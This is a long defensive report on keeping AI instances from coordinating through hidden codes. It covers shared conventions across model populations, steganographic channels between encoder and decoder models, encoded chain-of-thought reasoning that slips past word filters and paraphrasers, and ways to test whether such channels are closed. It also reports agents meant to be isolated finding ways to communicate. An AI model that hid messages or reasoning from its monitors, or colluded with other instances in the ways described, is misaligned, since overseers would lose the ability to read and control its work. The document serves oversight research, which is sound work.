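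The calculation no longer holds if all the encoders come to use the same code, because a decoder can then apply what it learned from one partner to the next. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, showed how easily a convention can spread among agents that keep changing partners. They repeatedly drew two of 24 copies of a model at random. Each named one of ten letters, and both gained points if the letters matched and lost points otherwise. The agents remembered their last five interactions, including their partners' choices, but their instructions did not identify those partners or mention a wider population.

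The whole population settled on one letter with all four models tested, and by round 15 with three of them. Populations of up to 200 agents also settled, at a similar speed relative to their size.

Rotating partners helped the convention spread. In a version with two letters, a Llama model almost always kept its letter after matching its partner, and switched to its partner's letter 97% of the time after a mismatch. Each agent therefore usually carried its last partner's letter into the next meeting. Populations also favoured particular letters even when single copies without a memory showed no preference, so an operator cannot predict a population's convention by testing one instance.

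A hidden code would be harder to spread than the convention in this game, where players saw each other's choices and needed to agree on only one letter. The encoder and decoder of a hidden code must agree on a meaning for each message, and the decoder may never see the secret, even after a wrong guess. Dineen and colleagues kept their pairs fixed, so their experiments do not show whether rotating partners would stop a code that forms through success feedback alone.

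Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may have recognised the game from their training text and reproduced its known outcome. The *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that contamination alone cannot explain the results. In their original experiments, Ashery and colleagues had already reworded the instructions and replaced the letters with random strings, and the populations still converged. These changes make it less likely that the models simply recalled a name, but a model could still recognise the structure of the game. This matters to a defender because models that merely recognise a famous game might form conventions less readily in ordinary work.

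Restricting which agents can talk to each other has mixed effects. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents using response patterns taken from four older models. For three of the four models, conventions formed fastest when any agent could meet any other. Giving each agent only four fixed partners slowed agreement by up to a factor of twelve, but in some cases lasting partnerships produced agreement where free mixing did not.

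Even when a population never agrees on a single convention, two neighbouring agents can still communicate using a local one that only they share. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, gave each of 16 agents three fixed partners. In the more centralised and clustered networks, several competing conventions tended to survive, and agents in tightly connected neighbourhoods coordinated better.

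Agents with many partners deserve particular attention. Ashery and colleagues found that a small group that always used a different letter could sometimes convert a population that had already settled on one. In the most uneven networks that Passaro and colleagues tested, this typically took 3% of the agents if they were the best connected, compared with 16% if they were chosen at random. In many deployments, one instance hands out work to all the others. If that instance keeps its memory while the others lose theirs, it could teach the same code to each new partner.

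### Putting the separation in place

An operator should start by closing routes that bypass the monitor, such as shared folders, message boards, caches and tools that store one instance's text where another can read it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside review by the AI evaluation group METR, reports that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate during a cyber evaluation in July 2026. Operators therefore need to check what instances can actually reach, including through services that nobody designed for messaging.

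The operator should give each instance a fresh memory for every exchange, starting with the decoder. If both instances send and receive, both are decoders. The operator also has to remove any old notes an instance can open, because a new context alone does not erase them. For work that continues over several exchanges, a trusted program can pass on the necessary facts in a fixed form, without the original wording. The monitor should still keep the complete history.

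Agents can get feedback from more than a score. In the incident-response task, the encoder could also see which connection the decoder blocked. An agent might infer success from a changed file, an error message or a partner's reply. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that a rule based on partners' recent choices described their agents' behaviour well, so hiding scores may achieve little if those choices remain visible.

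Where possible, the operator should withhold outcomes until the instances involved have shut down. A delay helps only if it lasts longer than their memory, because an agent with a numbered log can match a late result to an old message.

Pooling results slows learning without stopping it. If a decoder guesses at random among four values for ten rounds, the ten separate results contain about 8.1 bits of information. The total number of successes contains only about 2.5 bits, because it doesn't show which guesses were right. Over enough batches, a pair could still learn by changing one part of its code at a time. Averaging results over 100 pairs makes this much harder, because each pair's result moves the average by at most one percentage point.

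Partner rotation should come after these steps. If instances start with empty memories, rotation adds little, but it gives some protection when an instance keeps notes about a particular partner. If instances keep everything they have learned, rotation may instead spread a code from one pair to the next.

These restrictions make honest teams less effective, because agents that remember past work and learn from results avoid repeating mistakes. Dineen and colleagues point out that ordinary collaboration provides the same conditions that let the channels they studied form. An operator can limit this loss by applying the strictest separation only where one instance holds information that another must not receive. There, a trusted program or a person can study the results and improve both instances' instructions, so that they benefit from experience without learning directly from each other.

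## Using different models at the two ends

An operator who has removed shared seeds, varied the contexts and cleared the memories may still be running the same model at both ends. Two fresh copies have identical weights, so the encoder and decoder will often default to the same convention. The operator can make this less likely by using a different model as the decoder, but still has to deal separately with any prompts, files and clocks the two share.

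### What the swap removes

Different models assign different probabilities to the next word. Suppose a scheme hides bits in the sampler's draws, and the encoder's model gives four continuations a probability of 25% each. A draw of 0.62 selects the third. If the decoder's model gives the same four continuations 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, then 0.62 selects the second, so a decoder that tries to retrace the draw gets it wrong. Most schemes that depend on exact probabilities fail in this way, although *STEALTH* works with different models at the two ends. Using different models also gives no protection if both ends can call a third model and use it for their calculations.

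A model that hides a message by itself is more likely to rely on a convention, and many conventions come from text that every developer uses. Models from different companies can all use alphabetical order or rank a thunderstorm as worse than a cloudy sky. Dineen and colleagues gave 64 sentences that differed only in a meaningless string of letters to two copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The copies matched about 91% of the time before their first exchange. Alphabetical order is a likely basis for this agreement, and another developer's model could use it just as easily, though the experiment did not include one.

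Using a different model as the decoder can make agreement more likely. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that the encoder chooses code *i*, and *q*ᵢ the probability that the decoder does. They match with probability Σ *p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ. This is never more than the average of Σ *p*ᵢ² and Σ *q*ᵢ², the rates at which each model would match a copy of itself, but it can be more than the lower of the two. If the encoder's model splits 60% to 40% between two codes, two copies match 52% of the time. If the decoder is instead a model that always chooses the first code, the rate rises to 60%. Changing the decoder lowers the match rate only if the new model is less likely to choose the codes the encoder favors.

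### Agreement within a family

Models from the same family tend to prefer the same options. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* reports that restricting the pool of models to one family substantially raises agreement. When asked to coordinate on the Nottingham questions, three versions of Llama had a normalised coordination index of 2.50, compared with 2.18 for people. The full pool of seven models from three developers did clearly worse than people.

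Comparing the match rate within a family with the rate for the whole pool understates the effect of using different families at the two ends, because the pool also contains same-family pairs. With three Llama, two Qwen and two GPT-oss models, two randomly drawn runs come from the same family with probability (9 + 4 + 4)/49, or about 35%. If same-family runs match half the time and the whole pool matches 40% of the time, runs from different families match only about 35% of the time.

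The same arithmetic shows that a common cue can almost completely cancel this benefit. When the models were asked to choose a time of the week as a person from Nottingham would, two random runs matched about 95% of the time. If that score covers the whole pool, as it appears to, runs from different developers matched at least 92% of the time, even assuming that same-family runs always matched. The models converged on Saturday night because it is a popular time to go out, without any coordination between their developers.

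In these tests, models that are no longer current chose among listed options. Choosing the same code is harder, and nobody knows how much of the family effect carries over to it.

### Traits that pass between related models

When two models have closely related weights, training one on the other's text can also pass on traits that a reader cannot see in the text. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) used a prompt or extra training to give one copy of a model, the teacher, a trait such as a liking for owls. The teacher then wrote number sequences, computer code or step-by-step solutions to maths problems. The researchers filtered out explicit references to the trait and trained another copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. Training on number sequences alone substantially increased the student's preference for owls. Misaligned behaviour passed from teacher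 to student in the same way.

The transfer failed when the two models had different origins. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed a student based on GPT-4.1 nano, but not one based on Qwen2.5. But GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint, a saved state of a partly trained network. According to Scientific American, separately fine-tuned versions of one base model are also similar enough for traits to transfer.

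Cloud and colleagues offer a theorem to explain this. A sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, provided both started from the same weights. A simplified case shows why. Let Δ be the small change in weights that turned the original model into the teacher, and let the matrix *J* describe how the original model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ, and the overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

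Δ · *J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|²,

which is never negative. It doesn't matter whether the outputs concern owls or numbers. If the student started from different weights, its outputs would respond according to a different matrix, and the overlap could be positive or negative.

This transfer happened through training, which changed the student's weights, whereas a decoder has to read a message with the weights it already has. Cloud and colleagues could not reliably detect the traits when they gave models the data as context without training them on it. The experiment is therefore no evidence that a copy could read a hidden message in those numbers. *Nature* published the work in 2026, and according to Nature Asia, the researchers consider the mechanism unclear and the traits they tested simplistic.

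A defender should still consider this effect when choosing and training the second model. Fine-tuning the decoder on the encoder's old outputs could make their tendencies more alike, particularly if both derive from the same earlier model. Later experiments transferred traits between different architectures only after training the student to imitate the teacher. Paraphrasing the prompts or mixing data from several teachers mostly suppressed the effect.

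### Can only a copy read the message?

Researchers have tested whether a model writes messages that only another instance of itself can decode. They asked several models to encode a short message by any method, and gave the encoder and decoder the same list of numbers as a key. The best encoder was o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025. DeepSeek and Gemini models decoded its messages as well as o3-mini did, so identical weights gave no visible advantage.

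Attempts by o3-mini to hide messages in ordinary text suggest a reason. It often ignored the key and used a basic method, so a decoder without the key was at no disadvantage. The decoder could also try one method after another until something intelligible appeared.

Using the same model at both ends mattered more when the encoder had to invent the key. GPT-4.1 could decode about half of the messages it had correctly encoded, and other models had less success. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a narrow set of phrases, it became more likely to choose a key from them, and no other model could decode its messages.

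These models are old and had no tools for running code, so their success rates are weak evidence about current systems. The fine-tuning result is more likely to still apply, because it depends only on a shared preference that outsiders lack. A company that fine-tunes a model on internal documents and uses it as both encoder and decoder could create such a preference by accident. A monitor running the public version of the model might then miss a key that the encoder and decoder would both guess, so it needs to run the fine-tuned version.

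More recent models show a larger gap between readers that are copies of the encoder and readers that are different models. In the cross-reading test in *For Your Eyes Only*, different models succeeded on an average of 62% of the word pairs. The same-model rate was 100% because the test used only pairs on which every model had already succeeded with its own copy. Some of those successes were probably lucky, so copies might have scored lower on a fresh run, and the true drop from using a different model is likely smaller than 38 points.

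A 62% success rate also leaves a usable channel. The decoder had to find the target twice for a pair to count, so if its two answers were independent, it was right about 79% of the time on each. If the encoder sent the same bit nine times and the decoder took a majority vote, accuracy could rise above 97%. Repetition helps only if the errors are random, because a decoder that has the convention backwards will misread all nine copies.

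### Mixed pairs that learned a code

Models from different developers can also learn a code from feedback. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's Sol reached 65% in the game with four ready-made sentences. Dineen and colleagues used Sol's record of successful guesses to build a lookup table that gave each sentence the meaning feedback had most often confirmed. The table scored 61% on the same final messages, although it shares no weights with Sonnet and contains no information about English. The two ends therefore need very little else in common once the encoder uses its sentences consistently and the decoder learns which guesses were right.

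The code also depended on the particular game. When the researchers gave Sol the history of a different game between the same two models, its accuracy was only 33%. If the code had come mainly from the models' fixed tendencies, another game's history should have helped more.

Reversing the roles broke the channel. With Sol as encoder and Sonnet as decoder, Sonnet made the same guess on every final check and scored 25%. If a pair of models fails to communicate in one direction, an operator can't assume that it is safe in the other.

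Having the same developer did not reliably predict which pairs would succeed. In the incident-response task, GPT-5.6 Luna failed to establish a channel with Sol, although both are OpenAI models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 sometimes succeeded. In the game where Sol could read most of Opus's messages without any history, Opus had used an old trick, signalling through the first letters of its adjectives. In these experiments, the encoder's ability seems to have mattered more than its relation to the decoder.

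### Gaps in the measurements

There is little evidence on how often current models from different developers choose the same code before any exchange. Dineen and colleagues tested some mixed pairs before play began, with Sonnet or Opus as encoder and Sol as decoder, but they had told those encoders to keep the secret confidential. When they asked both ends to agree on a code, they used only copies of Sol. The other experiments covered choices among listed options, single-bit messages, or decoding by models that are now old. Without broader measurements, an operator can't say whether replacing the decoder with a different model cuts agreement by a tenth or by nine tenths.

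General trends are also an unsafe basis for extrapolation, because researchers disagree about whether models from different developers are becoming more alike. All of the models begin by learning to predict much the same public text, which makes them more similar, but developers then add longer and more elaborate training of their own, which could make them diverge.

Comparing two models' wrong answers gives a rough check on whether they share habits. If both models miss a multiple-choice question with four options and pick among the wrong ones at random, they will choose the same one a third of the time. A much higher rate suggests shared habits but doesn't prove them, since some wrong answers seem plausible to almost any reader, and a model's arithmetic mistakes may have nothing to do with its choice of code. A high rate is still a reason to look for another candidate, but a low rate doesn't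 show that the pair is safe.

### Choosing the second model

An operator has three main options.

| Replacement for the decoder | What changes | What is likely to remain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another developer's current model | Weights, output probabilities, privately held training data | Public text, common culture, ability to learn from feedback | A second supplier, and partners that may misunderstand each other |
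| An older or smaller model from the same developer | Weights, output probabilities, usually ability | Habits common to the family | Poorer work |
| A further-trained version of the same model | Some preferences and probabilities | Most of what the original model learned | Extra training, for the least certain benefit |

Another developer's model is the best first choice when the decoder needs to be capable. It shares the least with the encoder, and the family results suggest that its preferences will differ more. But a capable decoder is better at working out an unfamiliar code, so the operator still has to withhold feedback and clear the decoder's memory. An older model may be safer when the decoder's task is simple, such as filing a report or checking that a form is complete.

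Weaker models also hurt honest partners. In the game where two players assign disks on a board, GPT-oss-120B and recorded human choices reached a joint score of about 61. When the smaller GPT-oss-20B replaced GPT-oss-120B, the joint score was about 47, and nearly all of the loss fell on the human side.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* raises the risk that equally able models in a mixed team can also fail to coordinate because different things stand out to them. The paper's closest measurement is of groups that mix people with GPT-oss-120B. When the task was to coordinate, the mixed group's normalised index on the Nottingham questions was 0.87 lower than that of people alone. Telling the model to choose as a local would narrowed the gap to 0.49 on those questions, and from 0.54 to 0.09 on the Amsterdam questions. An operator can use such hints to restore cooperation between different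 models, but a hint that helps them agree on a meeting time may also help them agree on a code.

The choice of decoder also affects the monitor, which guesses codes best when it runs the same model as the decoder. If the decoder is an older model that the operator trusts more, the operator can use a copy of it as the monitor, which avoids relying on a suspect model and usually costs less. This works only for messages to the older model. If the stronger model also receives replies, it is a decoder too, and the monitor needs a copy of it to read them.

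## When one model writes and reads its own reasoning

Researchers call it encoded reasoning when a model hides an intermediate result early in its chain of thought, the working it writes before it answers, and uses that result later. Replacing the decoder is then impossible because the earlier and later parts of the chain share the same weights and context.

A model can do only a fixed number of steps in sequence for each token, so for longer calculations it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. This makes monitoring its chain of thought useful, because a plan that takes many steps has to pass through the text, where a monitor can read it unless the model has encoded it.

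A monitor with complete logs sees everything that the later part reads, so the two parts share no key that the monitor lacks.

### Training both ends at once

Separate instances need a focal point or a precedent to arrive at the same convention. A single model can learn a convention in training, because the same reward adjusts how it writes and how it reads. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* that a model can learn in parallel to produce a code and to respond to it.

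Suppose a model has to carry one of four equally likely values from an early passage to a later one by choosing among four harmless sentences. Let *p*(*s*|*v*) be the probability that it writes sentence *s* for value *v*, and *q*(*v*|*s*) the probability that it later takes sentence *s* to mean *v*. It carries the value correctly with probability

¼ Σ *p*(*s*|*v*) *q*(*v*|*s*),

where the sum runs over all values and sentences. The benefit of writing *s* for *v* more often is proportional to *q*(*v*|*s*), and the benefit of reading *s* as *v* more often is proportional to *p*(*s*|*v*).

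If all these probabilities start at exactly 25%, a small change to only the writing or only the reading doesn't help. But suppose the model happens to read the third sentence as the second value 26% of the time. Training then makes it write the third sentence for the second value slightly more often, which increases the benefit of reading it that way. A small chance difference can grow into a code without any reasoning at either end about what the other will do.

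When one model writes and reads its own reasoning, the convention is in its weights, so every instance of the trained model has it. Two separate instances could use it even with no common seed or history.

### Eighteen introductions

Roger and Greenblatt (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning*, using GPT-3.5-Turbo, a long-outdated OpenAI model. The model answered political questions from users whose short, invented biographies included their year of birth and whether they liked the president elected when they were a certain age. To agree with the user, the model had to work out the election year, recall who won, and combine that with the user's opinion of the winner.

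The researchers trained some copies to answer directly and others to begin with one of 18 bland introductions, each standing for a different presidential election from 1952 to 2020. A promise to think the matter over, for example, stood for 1972. Each group learned from 2,000 examples.

Copies that used the code agreed with the user 80% of the time, compared with 54% for copies that answered directly. As a control, the researchers trained copies to begin with one of the 18 introductions chosen at random. These copies did no better than those that answered directly, so the extra words alone did not explain the improvement.

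The 80% is an average over six training runs, and in two of them the model failed to learn the code properly. If those two runs did no better than answering directly, the other four averaged about 93%.

The training examples supplied the whole code, so the experiment shows that a model can use a convention but doesn't show that it would invent one. The code carried only one intermediate result, or about 4.2 bits of information. According to *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025), researchers have since also used reinforcement learning to teach models to encode information in generic phrases. Reinforcement learning rewards a model's own attempts instead of giving it examples to copy.

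### How much survives a rewrite

Roger and Greenblatt also tested whether a paraphraser could remove hidden information. They built six schemes out of programs that could call language models, rather than training models to hide information. They hoped these schemes would hide it at least as well as a model could by itself. The encoder answered a question while hiding a random string of bits, the paraphraser rewrote the answer, and the decoder tried to recover the string.

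GPT-4 wrote the answers in most of the tests, and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrote them. The researchers wanted a paraphraser too weak to read the hidden message and preserve it. One version of the paraphraser also saw the question and kept only what was relevant to it.

Rewriting almost always reduced the capacity to less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. At that rate, encoding one of the 18 election years would take about 1.4 kilobytes, so a hidden calculation that updated such a value at every step would need about that much text per step. But 100 kilobytes of reasoning could still carry about 300 bits, enough for a short password.

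The rewrites barely affected the quality of answers to maths questions, but they reduced measured performance on a set of general instructions by 8%. The researchers estimated that, at October 2023 prices and speeds, rewriting GPT-4's output would add 5% to the price and 50% to the waiting time.

Most of the schemes gave the encoder and decoder a shared code. Two used the same seed and settings to mark the text statistically, and two used a fixed list of ages or introductions. Roger and Greenblatt acknowledge that this may overstate the danger, since models might be unable to agree on such details themselves. They also warn that the schemes may understate the danger, because long training might lead advanced models to others that people would not think of.

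In one scheme, the encoder and decoder each had to come up with a code separately, knowing that they were working with a copy of themselves, and the encoder had to hide a 30-bit message. This was one of only two schemes that could get more than 1 bit per answer past the paraphraser. By the researchers' method of estimating capacity, 1 bit per answer corresponds to recovering the whole message about 4% of the time. So two copies of these old models did sometimes find the same code, but only rarely, and the answers were of relatively low quality, partly because of the format that the prompt required.

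The other scheme that passed more than 1 bit also didn't supply a code, but the model mostly wrote the message openly as a made-up name or acronym. In one story, the model used the message as the name of a town, and the paraphraser kept it. An average of 2 bits per answer still got through when the encoder substituted innocent answers for those a checker found suspicious.

The objection that the codes were supplied is less serious for a single model's reasoning than for separate instances, because a single model can learn its convention in training.

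### Codes that training produced

Skaf and colleagues tested whether this happens when developers penalise certain words in a chain of thought. They rewarded models for correct answers and subtracted points for forbidden strings, without giving the models a code or asking them to find one.

In one task, a 3-billion-parameter model tracked a coin through a series of flips. A simple filter penalised "Heads" and "Tails", and later their shorter forms. In a successful run, the model wrote "R" and "L" instead. Other runs produced "S" and "D", or "P" and "D". This variation suggests training created the convention, since a strong focal point should have produced the same letters each time.

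To check whether the later reasoning used the letters, the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reasoning themselves. The model was right 98% of the time without this interference, and 98% of the time when they supplied only the label for the first flip. Accuracy fell to 56% when they also supplied "R" regardless of the true result, and to 55% when they supplied "L" instead. A fixed letter would be wrong about half the time, so a model that relied on it should score about 50%.

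A second experiment penalised the model for using the names of characters in stories. The model began to use substitutes, and almost immediately did the same for names it had never seen in training. It had learned a general method of replacing names, so a monitor could not block the method by listing the substitutes seen so far.

These codes hid the reasoning only from a filter that looked for exact strings, and a person could often have understood them. When the researchers penalised the multiplication sign, the model first wrote "times", and after further bans it used a lookalike character. The coin code was also hard to learn, and only one of the three main runs found it within six hours.

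### Hiding a message and hiding a calculation

A stricter test requires the model to carry out a calculation within ordinary-looking text. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, compared this with the easier tasks of hiding values supplied in the prompt and reasoning in an unreadable format without disguising it. They switched off each model's separate chain of thought, so it had to do the hidden work in its visible answer.

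In one task, the model kept a running total while it answered an unrelated question, and recorded each total in the formatting of its answer. Most of the tests supplied the formatting code, so the model did not have to find a convention. Even so, current models given only instructions and examples could hide supplied values but not a calculation. They typically encoded the first few results correctly and then did no better than chance. The researchers think the models worked out those first results internally and wrote them down without reading them back.

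Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mid-sized Alibaba model, learned to hide supplied values almost perfectly within about 100 training steps. When it had to calculate the values itself, it reached only 69% accuracy after 760 steps, compared with 50% for guessing. Letting it design its own code did not help much.

Training on finished examples sometimes worked, but it took much longer. The table gives the training steps each model needed to encode a running total with 95% accuracy. Guessing would give 33%.

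| Model | Supplied values | Values the model had to calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not learned after 10,000 (39%) |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not learned after 21,000 (52%) |
| Inkling | 1,000 | Not learned after 2,000 (36%) |

Schulz and colleagues suggest that the model has too much to do at once. For each token, it has to read the last hidden value, update it, encode the new one and continue a sensible answer to another question. Their experiments did not test this hypothesis directly.

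One exception fits the hypothesis. In one task, the model looked for the best way to pack a bag by trying several combinations of items. It could try them in almost any way, so it could use those choices for the code. With only instructions and examples, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 tracked a hidden value through 24 steps without an encoding error. Its final answer was right 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it answered without written working. The other eight models failed under the same conditions.

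The packing task also showed that a model can learn to use a code when training rewards only the final answer. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B stayed at chance, but the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B reached 100% accuracy by the thirtieth training step. Its accuracy at encoding the intermediate values also rose to 100%, although training did not reward the encoding. The prompt still described the code, so the model only had to discover that the code was useful.

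The researchers changed one hidden value to check whether the models that succeeded were reading their own code. After the first three or four positions, no model returned to the correct sequence. Most carried the error forward, and the rest lost track of the sequence.

These results are reassuring about ordinary prose, since even a supplied convention was rarely enough, but less so about work full of arbitrary choices, such as variable names in computer code. More capable models also did better, and the researchers could not afford to run their strongest training methods on the leading models.

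### What an ideal paraphraser leaves

Even an ideal paraphraser would leave some capacity for a coded message. Motwani and colleagues separate writing into a choice of meaning and a choice of wording. An ideal paraphraser keeps the meaning and picks new wording at random, so the wording can no longer carry a message. If *h*(*x*) is the distribution of meanings the model might choose for a prompt *x*, the remaining capacity is at most *H*(*h*(*x*)), the entropy of that distribution.

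If four closing sentences all mean the same thing, this limit is 0 bits. If a problem has two solution methods, the limit is 1 bit when the model is equally likely to use either, and about 0.47 bits when it normally uses one of them 90% of the time and has to keep to that habit. Five independent checks can come in 120 different orders, which allows up to 6.9 bits.

Motwani and colleagues argue that, in practice, no scheme reaches the limit on average, partly because text can be ambiguous. "She has wings" might describe a bird or be a metaphor, so a decoder can't always tell which meaning the encoder chose. But a real paraphraser leaves traces of the original wording, which can raise the capacity above the ideal limit.

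Removing choices of meaning is risky because the paraphraser may not know which ones matter. A model may do two tasks in a particular order because of an event the paraphraser can't see. Roger and Greenblatt give the example of two commands in a program that only someone who understands the whole program can safely swap. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, found that information carried by the choice of reasoning step survived ordinary paraphrasing better than information carried by keywords, but a paraphraser that knew which kind of step to flatten removed much of it.

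### Separating the writer from the reader

The basic defense is to rewrite the reasoning between steps and let the model continue only from the rewritten text. Rewriting once, just before the final answer, takes less compute, but the model can then use hidden results throughout its reasoning. The operator also has to discard the original text and any stored internal calculations based on it, or the model can still use what the paraphraser removed when it continues.

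A fresh instance can finish the work from the rewritten text. This makes it easier to ensure that the original is gone, but an instance with the same weights still has any convention learned in training. A different model is less likely to have it. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) checks whether reasoning contains something private by comparing how much it helps the model that wrote it with how much it helps a trusted model of similar ability. If the text raises the first model's accuracy by 40 points and the second's by 10, the second model misses three quarters of the benefit. If the second model is weaker, the gap may reflect its lower ability instead of private content.

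An operator can also split a task among instances that each receive only part of the reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) points out that a hidden result would then have to be in the part given to the instance that needs it. In *Hand and Brain*, by Krzyzanowski, Arcuschin and colleagues, a small trusted model begins each step and a stronger one continues it. In a synthetic maths test, this cut capacity from 2.13 to 0.08 bits per decision, with 96% task accuracy.

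Developers can intervene earlier by changing how they train the model. The experiments by Skaf and colleagues are a reason not to penalise forbidden words in the chain of thought. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* adds that rewarding very short reasoning could push a model towards a private shorthand.

Another proposal in the roadmap is to train the writer while keeping the reader fixed. The model being trained begins the reasoning, and at a random point a frozen model, whose weights do not change, takes over. Training adjusts only the last step before the handover. In the earlier formula, this holds *q* constant, so the writer can learn only signals that the frozen model already understands, most obviously ordinary language. Nobody had implemented the method when the roadmap appeared, and it might slow learning.

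Developers can also apply the paraphraser during training. If the reasoning drifts into a private language, the paraphraser will probably garble it, and the resulting loss of reward pushes the model back towards readable text. But the model may instead learn a code that survives paraphrasing. Pairs of models have done this in experiments that trained them to communicate despite a paraphraser. Freezing the paraphraser keeps it from learning the code too, but the model can still find the paraphraser's weaknesses.

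The roadmap suggests training without a paraphraser and adding one only when the model is in use. If performance does not fall, that is some evidence that the model was not relying on information hidden in its wording. If the model has learned a code during that training, developers could instead train with one paraphraser and use a very different one afterwards, hoping that a code adapted to the first will fail against the second. A fall in performance is harder to interpret, because a paraphraser can also damage honest reasoning.

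## Testing whether the coordination has been broken

An operator can test whether the channel is broken by planting a secret that the task doesn't require and checking whether the decoder recovers it. The ordinary task score separately shows whether honest work has been damaged.

### The procedure in order

The operator first draws secret values at random, such as one of four labels to place in each file the encoder reads. The values must be unrelated to the task. If the secret were the urgency of a complaint, for example, an honest summary would reveal it. The values should also be equally likely. If one label appears in 70% of the files, a decoder that always guesses it will be right 70% of the time without reading anything.

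The operator has to record the secret behind each message, because the messages alone can't show whether the coordination has been broken. An encoder that picks one of four closing sentences at random uses each a quarter of the time, and so does an encoder that picks them by the secret value. Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues prove in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026) that without such a record, even an auditor who knows the exact distribution of messages generally can't determine how much private information they carry.

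The next step is to measure recovery with everything shared. If the pair can't communicate even then, there is no channel for the later steps to break. Asking both agents to get the secret across tests whether they can. If they have only their ordinary instructions, the test measures whether they would do it unasked, and a low score may mean only that they didn't try. A defender who wants to rely on missing shared resources, and not on the agents' good behaviour, therefore needs to test them with the explicit request.

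The operator then removes one resource at a time, and then several together. Removing only one can mislead because another resource may substitute for it. If a shared seed and a shared timestamp can each serve as the key, removing either one may leave recovery at 95%, while removing both reduces it to chance. Testing every combination of five resources takes 32 conditions. A shorter plan has 12: everything shared, each resource removed alone, all five removed, and each one restored alone. It can miss a channel that needs exactly two or three of the resources, so the operator should also test combinations of resources that look likely to work together.

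After each removal that seems to succeed, the operator should give the pair time to adapt before checking again. Dineen and colleagues found that a paraphraser disrupted an established code much more than it prevented new pairs from forming one. This period should last at least as long as two instances would work together in deployment. The checks shouldn't teach the agents anything, so the operator should run them on saved copies of the agents' histories and give no feedback on the answers.

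The operator records task performance at every step. Roger and Greenblatt scored answers from an encoder with nothing to hide, answers with a hidden message, and the same answers after a paraphraser had rewritten them. Comparing the first two scores shows how much hiding a message lowers the encoder's performance, and comparing the last two shows how much the defence lowers performance for all encoders. A good task score is not evidence that the channel has closed. In an experiment by Pandey and colleagues, a small model that leaked a private bit in every test message still sent 98.6% of incidents to the right place, compared with 98.9% for an honest one.

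### What the encoder reveals and what the decoder reads

A low recovery rate can mean that the encoder's messages don't carry the secret, or that they carry it and the decoder can't read it. Dineen and colleagues separate these cases with two measures. The first, compatibility, extends the earlier formula for a model that writes and reads its own code to *K* equally likely values:

*J* = (1/*K*) Σ *p*(*s*|*v*) *q*(*v*|*s*),

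where *p* again describes how the encoder writes and *q* how the decoder reads. *J* is how often this particular decoder recovers the value. The second measure is how often an ideal decoder would recover it if it knew the encoder's habits:

*V* = (1/*K*) Σ max *p*(*s*|*v*),

where the maximum is over the values and the sum is over the messages. *J* can't exceed *V*, because the best guess for any message is the value most likely to have produced it.

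Suppose the encoder writes a different closing sentence for each of four values. Then *V* is 100%, even if a new decoder can only guess, which makes *J* 25%. Now suppose the encoder keeps a fixed sentence for the first value but picks at random among the other three sentences for the remaining values. Then *V* is 50%, because an ideal decoder would always recognise the first value and would be right a third of the time on the others.

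Low *J* with high *V* is a warning that the messages already carry the secret but the decoder has not yet learned to read them. A few rounds of feedback, a copy of old logs or a better decoder model could turn the same messages into a working channel. In the sentence game of Dineen and colleagues, *V* already exceeded *J* early on, mostly in games that later ended with perfect accuracy. An operator who measured only *J* at that point would have judged those encoder-decoder pairs safer than they were.

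*V* is easy to overestimate. Suppose an encoder picks among four sentences at random, so that the true *V* is 25%, and an operator runs it five times for each value. Some sentences will appear more often with some values by chance, and putting the observed frequencies into the formula gives about 45% on average. The problem is worse with free text, because every message may be unique and so appear to identify its value perfectly.

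The remedy is to work out the meanings from one set of messages and score them on another. For free text, the operator can show a capable model old messages with their true values and ask it to decode new ones. Apart from sampling error, this can only underestimate *V*, because a cleverer reader might find a pattern the model missed.

### Controls

Three controls show where the decoder's information comes from. In the first, the operator replaces every message with the same standard reply, whatever the secret value is. The decoder should then recover the secret no more often than chance. If it does better, either the secret is reaching it by another route, such as a file that both agents can open, or it can predict the values.

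The standard reply should look like a normal message. The one Dineen and colleagues used lacked a closing phrase that appeared in all the final messages from GPT-5.6 Sol, so a decoder might have reacted to the unfamiliar ending. A second control avoids this problem by giving the decoder a genuine message that the encoder wrote for a different value. A decoder that reads the secret from the wording will name the wrong value. With Sol as encoder and decoder, it did so in all 160 cases, scoring 0% against the true value, well below the 25% expected from guessing.

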